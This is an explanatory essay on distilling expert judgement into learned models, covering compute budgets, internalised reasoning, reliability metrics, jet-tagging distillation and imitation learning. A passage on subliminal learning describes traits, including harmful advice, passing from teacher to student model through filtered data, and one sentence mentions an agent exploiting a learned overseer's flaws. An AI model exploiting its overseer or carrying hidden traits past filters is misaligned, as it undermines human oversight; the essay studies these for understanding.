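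In the conference version of the work, Khardon and Roth (1994) had already proved that learning can help in two ways. They gave an algorithm for a class of logical languages in which nobody has an efficient way to reason from formulas, and another for a class that nobody knows how to learn in the traditional sense, where the learner has to reconstruct the formula itself. The frozen pipes example shows why this is possible. Each stored claim is already a situation consistent with all the facts about the world, and reasoning from formulas is slow because it has to find such situations.

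### A fixed amount of computation

Psychologists call quick, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. According to *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023), people ordinarily need System 2 only when they notice that an automatic response is insufficient or risky.

A standard neural network cannot vary its computation in this way. It passes every input through the same layers, and a language model repeats that pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. If it answers with a single token, a trivial question gets as much computation as a very difficult one of the same length. A model that writes a chain of thought can use more computation by writing more tokens. *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes another approach, where the model revises its internal state several times before it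 answers.

Suppose a network can carry out at most *B* steps, and some inputs take more than *B* steps to solve by any procedure. Then the network cannot answer all of those inputs correctly, however many labels it trains on. It can store some of the answers in its parameters, but there may be far more of these inputs than it can store answers for.

A larger budget helps, but it applies to every input. If an expert needs ten steps for 98% of inputs and 1,000 steps for the rest, it averages about 30 steps. A network with a budget of ten steps fails on the hard 2%. With its budget raised to 1,000, it can handle every input but uses about 33 times as many steps as the expert, so it saves money only if each of its steps is much cheaper.

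However, a task may need fewer sequential steps than the expert takes. Someone adding 32 numbers one at a time makes 31 additions in a row. A network can add them in pairs, then add the 16 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in five rounds. The fixed budget is a serious limit only when the task has no such shortcut or training fails to find it.

### Deliberate procedures as direct answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested which deliberate procedures a language model could learn to skip. They used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model now several generations old. They ran a slow procedure on questions without known answers, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give the final answers directly.

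To remove unreliable labels, they ran the procedure repeatedly on most tasks and kept the majority answer. When the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, they presented each pair in both orders and kept only the verdicts that did not change.

| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow procedure | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
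| Tracking a coin through described flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions with a misleading opinion attached | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging chatbot replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the letter and coin tasks, the slow procedure rephrased the question before answering it. On the trivia task, it rewrote the question to leave out the opinion. To judge two replies, it listed criteria, scored each reply on every criterion and averaged the scores. This took about 2,118 tokens, compared with four for the trained model. When the two replies swapped places, the trained model changed its verdict in 12.2% of cases and the slow procedure in 30.4%.

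The student beat its teacher on three tasks, which is possible because the filter removed many of the teacher's mistakes. On the letter task, training on unfiltered answers gave 87.5%. Some of the gain did not come from the slow procedure. Training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised its score from 30.0% to 69.5%. On the coin task, adding a reminder that "flip means reverse" raised the score for direct answers from 56.1% to 66.8%.

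The method clearly failed on the mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues trained the student on 7,461 answers produced by an ordinary chain of thought, the slow procedure for this task, and 56.8% of those answers were right. The student scored about 7%, no better than the untrained model given eight examples. A more likely reason than imperfect labels is that each step in a mathematics problem usually needs the result of the step before, whereas a judge can weigh several criteria side by side. A student that had learned to reproduce the training answers, errors included, would have scored far above 7%.

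Most of the tests used questions of the same kind as the training questions, but Yu and colleagues also tested the judge on MT-bench, a collection of varied tasks for chatbots. Its agreement with people there was 72.4%, compared with 64.5% for the slow procedure, so the judge's improvement extended beyond the kind of questions it was trained on.

### Removing the written steps gradually

A model may fail to learn to answer directly because answers alone give it too little to learn from. Yuntian Deng and colleagues introduced a remedy in 2024. They train the model to write all the steps, then remove the steps a few at a time as training continues. The method worked well for multiplying large numbers, and more recent research explains why.

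Much of that research uses parity, a larger version of the coin task. Some of the coins in a row form a secret group, and the answer is whether the number of heads in that group is even or odd. This is easy to compute for anyone who knows the group. But finding the group from answers alone is extremely difficult, because someone who knows all but one of its coins still can't predict the answer better than chance.

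Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a simplified transformer (the kind of network behind language models) can learn parity efficiently if its training includes the intermediate results and then removes them. These results show whether small groups of coins have an even or odd number of heads, so they reveal which coins belong together. Training removes them one layer at a time, starting with the pairs, and each layer of the network takes over one layer of the calculation. For a secret group of 32 coins, the network needs five layers and five stages of training. It needs the intermediate results to learn the task, but once trained it answers in a single pass without them.

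The proof relies on several simplifications, including a network whose connections suit the structure of the problem. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary small transformers on related tasks. One task was to add a series of up to 25 numbers, keeping a running total that wraps around to zero at *n*. The researchers ran each configuration 30 times. Training on final answers alone failed, while training on all the written steps succeeded. Gradually removing the written steps during training often produced networks that gave the right answer without them, even with a single layer.

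A network was less likely to learn direct answers for clocks with a prime number of hours, 11 or 13, than for clocks with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because a total on a 12-hour clock splits into smaller problems. If the total leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11 o'clock, and the network can work out both remainders in parallel. An 11-hour clock doesn't split this way. This explanation is a conjecture, though they prove that a small network can represent the clocks that split into small factors.

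The direct answers were also less robust when Tsilivis and colleagues tested the networks on numbers drawn differently than in training, so that the totals differed. Networks that wrote out their steps did about as well as before, but those that had learned to answer directly were much less likely to stay accurate. In the runs the researchers plotted, accuracy on the changed inputs fell as training removed more steps, a loss that a test on inputs like those in training would not have shown.

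A likely cause, according to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), is that a model can fit its training questions with patterns that do not hold generally. However, *CausalFlip* (2026) finds that models trained to drop their written reasoning about cause and effect still have internal states similar to those of models that write it. On one group of questions, the similarity just before the answer was 0.89 (where 1 means the same direction), compared with 0.12 for models trained without written reasoning. But this comparison used test questions, and similar internal states on these do not guarantee similar answers on unfamiliar ones.

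The loss can sometimes be avoided. For parity, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer network can learn to answer correctly on every possible input. They also trained models on a mixture of long and short chains of thought, and some of these could either answer directly or write out the full steps. The owner of such a model can use direct answers for routine work and request the full steps when an input looks unusual. This matters most where mistakes could hurt someone. *EFT-CoT* (2026), for instance, trains a model to produce the replies of an eight-stage emotion-focused therapy procedure directly, to save tokens and time. That shortcut might fail for a distressed client with an unusual history.

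### What a chain of thought adds to the labels

If the labels include the expert's steps, the model can learn a step and repeat it more times on inputs that need more work. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses when this succeeds.

Their expert is gradient descent, a procedure that starts with a poor guess and repeatedly makes small corrections. Each task is to estimate *D* unknown numbers from *L* examples. The model trains on *K* steps of the expert's work on each of *M* tasks, and then has to continue on a new task for more than *K* steps. In the limit of large problems, it learns the expert's rule exactly if

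M(K − 1) / D > max(1, D/L)

With 96 unknown numbers and at least 96 examples per task, the formula requires more than 96 tasks if the model is trained on two steps of each, but only about 24 if it is trained on five. With just 60 examples per task, training on two steps requires at least 154 tasks. Longer worked solutions can therefore replace some of the variety in the training tasks.

With too little training, the model can follow the expert closely for a few steps and then go wrong, with errors that either add up or grow at each further step. When each task has few examples, adding worked steps can make long reasoning worse until there are enough of them to make it stable. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same behaviour in experiments with somewhat more realistic networks. However, each step here is a list of numbers, and sentences in a language model may behave differently. A model that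 reasons well up to the length of its training examples may still fail on a hard input that needs more steps.

### How a few hard inputs cause most failures

Suppose that 98% of an insurer's claims are typical and its model gets 0.1% of them wrong. It gets 30% wrong among the other 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show what an average can hide:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.00698

The overall error rate is about 0.7%. In 100,000 claims, the model makes 98 mistakes on typical claims and 600 on hard ones, so about 86% of its mistakes occur on the 2% of claims that are hard.

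Halving the error rate on typical claims prevents 49 mistakes, while halving it on hard claims prevents 300. A test of 1,000 random claims would contain only about 20 hard ones, with about six mistakes among them, too few to show which kinds of hard claim go wrong.

The damage also depends on how much the claims are worth. If a typical claim is worth $500 and a hard one $100,000, the mistaken decisions involve about $60 million. The same number of mistakes spread evenly over all claims would involve about $1.7 million. If the hard claims were the small ones, the insurer could safely ignore the problem.

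### When hard inputs stop being rare

The case for the model holds only if typical inputs make up nearly all of the work and a procedure that takes little compute can handle them. In the example, the share of hard inputs stays at 2%. But people can change that share, and the model's use can lead them to do so.

Users may bring a model the questions they could not answer themselves. If the share of hard questions rises from 2% to 20%, the error rate in the example rises from 0.7% to about 6%. But questions that are hard for the user are not always hard for the model. For example, a translation program may easily translate a letter that its recipient cannot read. The asymmetry holds if the training labels come from questions that users actually send, and if most of those are easy for the model.

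Opponents are more dangerous because they look for the model's errors. A fraudster who discovers one kind of false claim that the model approves can file it repeatedly. If such claims make up 1% of the total, the error rate more than doubles, to about 1.7%. The average error on ordinary claims would not reveal this. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites research on distilled models for computer code, in which a student's performance fell by up to 285% more under deliberate attack, although ordinary accuracy tests had missed many of the differences from its teacher.

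The asymmetry can hold despite fraud if each attempt is expensive, each success gains little, and the insurer can correct the model before the fraudster has repeated the trick many times. It does not hold if the fraudster has a copy of the model and can test millions of claims privately, or if a single success is catastrophic. The expert assessor may have weaknesses too, but she would notice a fraudster testing her a million times.

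A system that optimises against the model can find its errors without hostile intent. Suppose a planning program proposes options, a learned model scores them, and the program carries out the highest-scoring one. If the model wrongly rates one option in 1,000 above all the sound ones, a program that considers ten options has a 1% chance of including such an option, and therefore of choosing it. With 1,000 options, the chance is 63%. In an experiment described later, an agent found the flaws of a learned overseer.

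The asymmetry still holds here if the program considers few options, or if the expert checks the option the model scores highest before anyone acts on it. Checking one option out of 1,000 is far less work for the expert than scoring them all. But if the expert rejects that option and the program simply tries again, it may find another option that the model overrates, so the model also has to learn from the rejection.

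Automating easy cases also changes the work left for people. Suppose a typical claim takes the assessor ten minutes and a hard one takes three hours. Of every 100 claims, the 98 typical ones take about 16 hours in total and the two hard ones take six. A model that handles all the typical claims, and can recognize the hard ones, removes 98% of the claims but only 73% of the assessor's work. Her average claim then takes three hours, up from about 13 minutes, so an insurer that keeps only 2% of its assessors will soon have a backlog.

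The asymmetry remains after this change because typical claims still cost almost nothing to decide, but the saving is smaller than you would expect from the number of automated claims. It may shrink further if quick decisions encourage customers to file claims they would not have bothered with before. The model can handle the new claims if they are mostly ceiling stains, but the insurer will need more assessors if they are disputes that customers used to give up on.

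## What the learned model copies and what it loses

Before an insurer hands its claims to a model, it will probably test the model on old claims and compare its score with the assessor's. Even if the scores are equal, the model and the assessor may get different claims wrong. This matters because the insurer may know from experience where its assessor makes mistakes, while the model's mistakes may be in claims that nobody thinks to check.

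### Accuracy, agreement, calibration and reliability

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a system answers correctly. Agreement is the share on which the learned model gives the same answer as the expert, whether or not that answer is right. If *s*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x*, *t*(*x*) the expert's answer and *y* the right one, then over *n* inputs

accuracy = (number of inputs with s(x) = y) / n

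agreement = (number of inputs with s(x) = t(x)) / n

Here are ten invented claims.

| Claim | Amount | Right verdict | Assessor | Model | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | $400 | pay | pay | pay | 90% |
| Burst pipe | $900 | pay | pay | pay | 90% |
| Hotel room, heating failed | $300 | pay | pay | pay | 90% |
| Frozen pipe | $700 | pay | pay | pay | 90% |
| Subsidence | $60,000 | pay | pay | refuse | 90% |
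| Ceiling stain | $200 | pay | refuse | pay | 80% |
| Ceiling stain | $250 | refuse | pay | refuse | 80% |
| Crossed-out form | $150 | pay | pay | pay | 80% |
| Broken window | $350 | refuse | refuse | refuse | 80% |
| Disputed leak | $20,000 | refuse | refuse | pay | 80% |

The assessor and the model each get eight of the ten claims right, an accuracy of 80%. They make their mistakes on different claims, so they agree on only six. The assessor's mistakes involve $450, while the model's involve $80,000.

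High agreement would not show that the model had copied the expert's mistakes either. Two systems can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so two systems that are each 99% accurate agree on at least 98% of inputs, even if they never make the same mistake. A model that agrees with a 99% accurate expert 98% of the time may therefore avoid all of the expert's mistakes but make just as many on other inputs.

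Agreement can also compare probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "pay" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 60%. They reach the same verdict, but the student is much less sure. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two possible answers is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. It is zero if they are equal and about 0.23 in this example.

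Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, gives the standard definition: for every level of confidence *r*, the system is right on a share *r* of the answers it gives with that confidence. To measure how far a system falls short, engineers sort its answers into groups of similar confidence. They take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. The result is the expected calibration error. In the table, the model is right on four of the five claims where its confidence is 90% and on four of the five where it is 80%, so the error is

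0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.80| = 0.05

A well-calibrated system can still be useless. Huang points out that if all answers are equally common, a model that ignores its input and gives each answer the same probability is perfectly calibrated.

Reliability, as explained earlier, means rarely failing on the inputs that matter, or at least giving warning. To turn this into a test, the insurer can list the kinds of claim that matter and set a limit ε for each kind *g*:

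Pr(the answer is wrong and carries no warning | the input is of kind g) ≤ ε_g

To pass this test, the model has to succeed on every kind of claim on the list, whereas in an accuracy score, success on burst pipes can make up for failure on subsidence. In the table, the model refuses the subsidence claim with 90% confidence, so nothing would prompt anyone to review the decision.

### The retention assumption

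People often skip the extra measurements and assume that a student with its teacher's score has its teacher's abilities. Wang calls this the retention assumption. If *m* is the headline metric and *c* is some other capability that matters in use, such as calibration or declining questions it can't answer, the assumption is

m(student) ≈ m(teacher) implies c(student) ≈ c(teacher)

The ten claims are a counterexample because equal accuracy there goes with very different performance on the expensive ones. Wang compares distillation to a projection. A ball and a flat disc can cast the same round shadow, so you can't tell them apart from their shadows alone. Similarly, training constrains the student only on the outputs that engineers record for the training inputs. A student that answers questions from a set of documents may give the teacher's answer but cite a passage that doesn't support it,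 and a test that checks only the answers will miss this.

Wang therefore wants engineers to compare teacher and student on each capability separately, using inputs that strain that capability. He also wants them to publish the losses and explain why they are acceptable. For the insurer, that could mean a separate comparison on 500 subsidence claims. Wang does not ask for a perfect copy, and some of the teacher's behaviour is better lost, such as the assessor's mistakes about ceiling stains.

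The argument proves that the assumption can fail, but not how often or by how much. Measuring this requires experiments that compare teacher and student input by input.

### Thirty pairs of teacher and student

A detailed recent comparison comes from particle physics. When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, the quarks and gluons they produce turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. A jet from a top quark usually contains three dense clusters of particles, while a jet from a lighter quark or a gluon usually contains one. A jet tagger is a program that scores how likely each jet is to have come from a top quark. The experiments strictly limit how much computation a tagger may use, so physicists want small ones.

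In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled each of six teachers, which had different designs and 0.7 to 2.7 million parameters, into five students with about 200,000 parameters. The students trained on 1.2 million jets, learning from each jet's true label (weight 0.3) and the teacher's softened probability (weight 0.7). For comparison, they also trained each student on the true labels alone. They repeated every training run three times and tested on another 400,000 jets.

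They used two main measures of performance. The first, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen top jet scores higher than a randomly chosen background jet, which comes from a lighter quark or a gluon. The second is background rejection. Background jets far outnumber top jets in real collisions, so physicists need a tagger that lets very few through. The researchers set the threshold so that half of the top jets pass, then measure the fraction of background jets that also pass. A rejection of 500 means that one in 500 does. They also report the rejection at a stricter threshold that only 30% of top jets pass.

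The student improved in all 30 teacher-student pairs, on both AUC and background rejection at the 50% threshold. The average gain in rejection ranged from 9% with the weakest teacher to 40% with the strongest. A teacher's strength mattered much more than its design. The two teachers pretrained on other data produced the best students, but when the researchers combined three networks without pretraining into a teacher about as good as one of these two, its students did about as well.

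The best student, which came from a separate experiment on student size, has the symmetries of special relativity built in and learned from the strongest teacher.

| | Strongest teacher | Best student | Same student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.1 million | 181,000 | 181,000 |
| AUC | 0.98769 | 0.98772 | 0.98635 |
| Background jets let through (50% of top jets pass) | 1 in 644 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 482 |
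| Background jets let through (30% of top jets pass) | 1 in 2,556 | 1 in 2,707 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Operations per jet | 197 million | 28.6 million | 28.6 million |
| Jets per second on a graphics processor | 18,286 | 40,269 | 40,269 |

The student matched its teacher with a seventh of the operations, although it ran only about twice as fast. Its lead at the stricter threshold is too small to mean much. Of about 200,000 background jets in the test set, the student mistook about 74 for signal (1 in 2,707) and the teacher about 78 (1 in 2,556). This row is still the most useful for judging reliability because it covers rare failures. The student's failures were about as rare as the teacher's.

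The smallest student, a standard transformer with about 1,200 parameters, gained nothing from distillation. Its AUC was 0.97422 without a teacher and 0.97401 with the strongest teacher, and its probabilities were no closer to the teacher's afterward. A network with the best student's design and about 1,800 parameters did improve, from 0.98491 to 0.98567, roughly matching the weakest teacher, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters. The size at which distillation stops working therefore depends on how well the student's design suits the task.

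### Whose mistakes the students made

Models with equal scores could still make different mistakes, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at which background jets each student wrongly accepted. They split these jets by whether the teacher had correctly rejected them or had wrongly accepted them too. These are the counts for the standard transformer with 188,000 parameters, before and after distillation.

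| Teacher | Student wrong, teacher right | Student and teacher both wrong | All the student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the six | 185 → 87 | 329 → 372 | 514 → 459 |
| Third strongest | 253 → 88 | 261 → 283 | 514 → 371 |
| Strongest | 303 → 100 | 211 → 235 | 514 → 335 |

After distillation from the strongest teacher, the student stopped making 203 mistakes that the teacher did not make and started making 24 that the teacher did. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes after distillation but corrected more mistakes than it added.

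Most of the shared mistakes were not copied. The student already shared 211 mistakes with the strongest teacher before learning anything from it, presumably because some background jets look like top jets. But students did copy some mistakes. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did, which would not happen if the shared mistakes came only from difficult jets.

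The researchers then sorted the jets of each class into ten equal groups by the probability that the teacher gave to the right answer. In nearly every group, distillation moved the students' predictions closer to the right answer, because the teacher's predictions were closer to it than theirs. The exception was the tenth of top jets on which the teacher was least confident of the right answer. The teacher scored about half of these as background. Students trained without a teacher did better on these jets than the teacher, and distillation made the students worse on them.

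Part of the students' initial advantage comes from how the group was selected. Almost any other tagger would compare well with the teacher on jets chosen because the teacher did badly on them. But the harm from distillation is real, because it was measured by comparing the same student on the same jets, trained with and without a teacher. An average over all jets hides this harm because the gains on the other jets are much larger.

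The students also became more alike after distillation from the same teacher. The standard transformer and the network with built-in symmetries gave almost the same predictions in every group, so a physicist who used one to check the other would catch few of the mistakes both had learned from the teacher.

This is strong evidence that a small student can match a teacher on inputs like those it trained on. But the evidence comes from one task with two possible answers, and the students' training data included the true label of every jet. An insurer with only its assessor's verdicts has no true labels to correct the assessor's mistakes.

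### Why agreement stays below 100%

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found large differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities, even when the student had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly. The main reason was that training did not find the matching parameters. Closer agreement with the teacher also did not always make the student more accurate.

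Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, studied the same question with different amounts of training data. In one test, they trained a teacher on all of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They then trained students of the same design on part or all of it, using either the true labels or the teacher's probabilities. With a tenth of the photographs, the students got 35.4% right after learning from labels and 60.8% after learning from the teacher's probabilities. With all the photographs, they got 74.4% and 76.5% right.

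The teacher's probabilities are most useful when data is scarce because they carry information from photographs that are not in the student's training data. Replacing them with the teacher's single top choice consistently reduced the gain. Modifying the true labels to give every wrong class the same small probability gained less than one percentage point. The teacher's probabilities evidently help by indicating which wrong classes are plausible.

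Agreement never reached 100% in these experiments either, but unlike in Stanton and colleagues' results, it rose and fell with the student's gain in accuracy. A likely explanation is that a student with little data has a lot to learn from its teacher, so agreeing with it more makes the student more accurate. With plenty of data, the student already knows most of what the teacher could teach it, and the remaining disagreements may include cases where the teacher is wrong.

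A weak teacher can even hold back a student that has enough data. On a collection of 75,750 photographs of food, Lanzillotta and colleagues used a teacher that classified only 70.8% correctly. Students that learned from it reached 75.1%, while students that learned from the labels reached 81.8%. (How a learner can outdo its supervisor is a subject for the section on weak-to-strong reasoning.)

The losses may also fall mainly on certain groups. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik and colleagues (2021) found that distillation can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups, such as classes with few examples. They traced this to mistakes that the student copied from its teacher and made worse. Wang cites other work that found uneven effects across classes and groups. An insurer with eighty burst pipes for every case of subsidence should therefore expect its model to do worse on subsidence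 than its average accuracy suggests, and should test those cases separately.

### What happens to the expert's uncertainty

An expert who is unsure can say so, and the learned model is more useful if it does the same. Whether it does depends on what the labels contain. Suppose that, when asked for a recipe with leeks, the expert suggests soup 60% of the time and a tart 40% of the time. If engineers record only one answer and it is soup, the label omits the 40% chance of a tart.

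Cui and Pei (2026) tested this in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the teacher and an even smaller model as the student. On questions about biomedicine, students that trained on one sampled answer per question gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. Students that trained on five gave answers closer in meaning to the reference answers (a similarity of 0.353 instead of 0.319), and the variation in their answers matched the teacher's somewhat better.

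If the teacher's numerical answers vary randomly around some value with variance σ², the average of *k* answers has variance σ²/*k*. Cui and Pei prove that for a simple linear student, the variation between students trained on different samples falls at the same rate. An insurer that averages five assessors' estimates for the same repair cuts the random part of the variance to a fifth, but does not remove a mistake that all five make.

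The narrowing did not occur in every test. When small classifiers learned to read handwritten digits from the teacher's top choice alone, their uncertainty was close to the teacher's. In another test with the same language models, where every student had the same starting parameters and training answers, the difference in variation was negligible, possibly because a student can learn about uncertainty from groups of similar inputs. If 60 of 100 nearly identical requests are labeled "soup" and 40 are labeled "tart", a student that can't tell the requests apart should learn to suggest each in about that proportion. It can't do this for an unusual input that resembles nothing in the training data. The evidence from such small, old language models is too weak to settle how much uncertainty is lost in current ones.

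The student can also lose its teacher's calibration, as Huang shows with an example. One remedy is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. Suppose an insurer wants the set to contain the right answer 95% of the time. It takes 1,000 claims that the model did not train on and scores each by how badly the model's probabilities fit the right answer. It sorts the scores from best to worst and uses the 951st as a threshold. For a new claim, the set contains every answer that scores no worse than the threshold.

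The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, as long as the new claims resemble the 1,000. But a poor model will often produce the set "pay or refuse", which always contains the right answer but doesn't help anyone choose. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all inputs. Huang notes that the set could contain the right answer for 99% of easy inputs and only 50% of hard ones. If 98% of inputs are easy, the average is still 98%. No method can guarantee the same rate for every input without assumptions about the data.

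It may work better to train the student to predict uncertainty directly. One sign that a language model is making up an answer is that its answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly, but asking repeatedly is slow. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions. They trained a small network to predict the spread of meanings from the language model's internal state, before it writes any answer. They then measured how often a question the language model gets wrong receives a higher uncertainty score than one it gets right, where guessing would give 0.5.

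| Method | Trivia questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of 32 sampled answers (the teacher) | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Small network that predicts this spread | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Small network trained on whether answers were right | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Sampled answers grouped by meaning | 0.804 | 0.663 |

The student kept nearly all of the teacher's ability to detect mistakes and needed no sampling. But the teacher was not very good at detecting them, and a network that used similar compute and learned directly from right and wrong answers did better on both sets. If an engineer can find out whether past answers were right, that information is more useful than a faithful copy of an indirect signal. A later section explains how to use such scores to decide when to consult the expert.

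### When the expert misses something

Suppose damage from subsidence depends partly on the soil, but the assessor never looks at soil reports. A model could learn to predict her verdicts perfectly and still misjudge every house on clay, and comparing its predictions with her verdicts would not reveal the problem.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this situation mathematically. Let *t*₀ be the right answer, *t* the teacher's and *s* the student's, all as numbers. The imitation error is half the average of (*t* − *s*)², and the true error is half the average of (*t*₀ − *s*)². Since *t*₀ − *s* equals (*t*₀ − *t*) + (*t* − *s*), squaring and averaging gives

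true error − imitation error = teacher's error + average of (t₀ − t)(t − s)

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, *t* − *s* is always zero, so the imitation error and the last term are both zero. The student's true error then equals the teacher's.

The last term explains why some disagreement can be good. Suppose a repair should cost $10,000 and the assessor estimates $7,000. Two models that estimate $6,000 and $8,000 each differ from her by $1,000, so a measure of agreement scores them equally, even though the $8,000 estimate is closer to the truth.

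In Hara and Hino's model, the right answer depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. They prove that as this factor becomes more important, the student's training and imitation error stay exactly the same, but its true error rises, and it rises faster for complex tasks. An engineer who watches only the imitation error would see successful training and wouldn't notice the rise.

If the student is too small, by contrast, both errors stay high. A larger student helps if the imitation error is high, but if only the true error is high, the engineer needs a better teacher or labels from another source. The proof applies to simplified networks and assumes the missing factor is unrelated to everything the teacher represents. In practice, soil type might correlate with a house's age or location, so the assessor could partly account for it without knowing.

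To detect this kind of omission, someone has to find the right answers independently. An insurer could compare old verdicts with what later happened to the houses. This is harder when the expert's considered judgement is the only standard, as in Christiano's counterfactual oversight, because no later event settles whether the overseer should have objected to a trade.

### Traits that pass on without anyone intending it

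A student can also pick up traits that have no visible connection with its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in their 2025 paper of the same name. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed everything except plain numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The original model chose the owl about 12% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, and the student chose it more than 60% of the time.

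Students trained on filtered numbers from a teacher that gave harmful advice sometimes gave harmful advice too. This transfer of traits mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any model could learn.

The explanation depends on shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student both begin with the same parameters, and a small change Δ to the parameters gives the teacher its new trait. For any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. A student that takes a small training step to match the new outputs changes its own parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this moves it towards the teacher, we multiply the two directions:

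Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different *J*, and the argument no longer applies. The proof covers only one small step, but the experiments with owls suggest that the effect can persist through longer training.

A person doesn't share starting weights with a model, so labels from a human expert can't cause subliminal learning through this mechanism. But in iterated amplification, a model learns from answers that copies of itself helped to produce. If the copies have an unwanted trait, removing suspicious answers from the training data may not stop the model from learning it. A person combines the copies' answers into the final one, which might weaken the effect, but the owl experiment did not test this.

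### When experts disagree with one another

Agreement with "the expert" is harder to interpret if different experts give different answers. For example, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked human judges, mostly graduate students, and the language model GPT-4 which of two chatbot replies was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time.

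We can work out the highest score that was possible. Suppose a share *q* of judges prefers the more popular reply in some pair. Two randomly chosen judges then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

A system that always picks the more popular reply agrees with a random judge with probability *q*, and no system can do better. If *q* is the same for every pair, 81% agreement between judges means *q* is about 0.89. If the judges are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the others, the highest possible agreement is 81%. The highest possible agreement therefore lies between 81% and 89%, depending on how the disagreements are distributed.

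GPT-4's score of 85% could be the best possible or about four points short of it, and the averages alone don't show which. They also don't show whether GPT-4 was wrong on pairs where the judges were unanimous, which would be much more worrying than taking one side of an even split. To find out, researchers need several verdicts on the same input, which makes human labels even more expensive.

Disagreement also makes it less clear what a learned model should copy. If four assessors would pay a claim and one would refuse it because she suspects fraud, a model that predicts only the majority verdict will leave out her suspicion. A model that predicts the share of assessors who would refuse can at least show that they disagree.

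### When the reliability of single answers survives

The best jet tagger kept its teacher's low false-alarm rate, but the conditions were favourable. The teacher was strong, and the student had a design suited to the task and enough parameters to follow the teacher. The training data included the true labels and came from the same source as the test data. For an insurer, the nearest equivalent would be a model trained on many claims with known correct outcomes, and used only on the same kinds of claims.

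The learned models lost their teachers' reliability when one of these conditions failed. The smallest transformer could not imitate its teacher, and the distilled taggers got worse on the top jets that their teacher misjudged. In Hara and Hino's analysis, a student trained only on its teacher's labels could not recover what the teacher had left out. The models preserved uncertainty best when it was part of the training target, as in the network trained to predict the spread of answers.

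Even the successful tagger was tested only in a limited way. Its false alarms were rare on average, but a laboratory interested in one unusual kind of jet would have to count mistakes on that kind separately. The tagger's decisions also have no effect on the mix of jets it receives. A model whose answers affect its later inputs can fail in further ways, because one mistake may lead to situations its training data never covered.

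## Imitation over many steps

Suppose an insurer trains a model on an assessor's files to handle a whole claim, from the first letter to the payout. If the model asks a customer for a photograph she has already sent, her next letter will be confused or angry, and the model has to answer that too. The assessor never made this mistake, so the files contain no such letter and no example of a good reply. The model will probably answer badly, making the customer's next letter even less like those in the files.

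Compounding error occurs when one mistake leads a model into situations absent from its training data, where it is more likely to make another. A tiny error rate per decision can then become a large error rate per task.

The simplest way to imitate an expert over many steps is behaviour cloning, which trains a model only on the expert's own trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of a task). Daumé's lecture slides, *imitation learning*, use the example of Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles such as pipes. Engineers record an expert playing, store each situation with the buttons the expert pressed, train a model on these pairs and let it play. The expert never gets stuck next to a pipe, so the model never learns how to get away from one.

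### How one mistake spoils the rest

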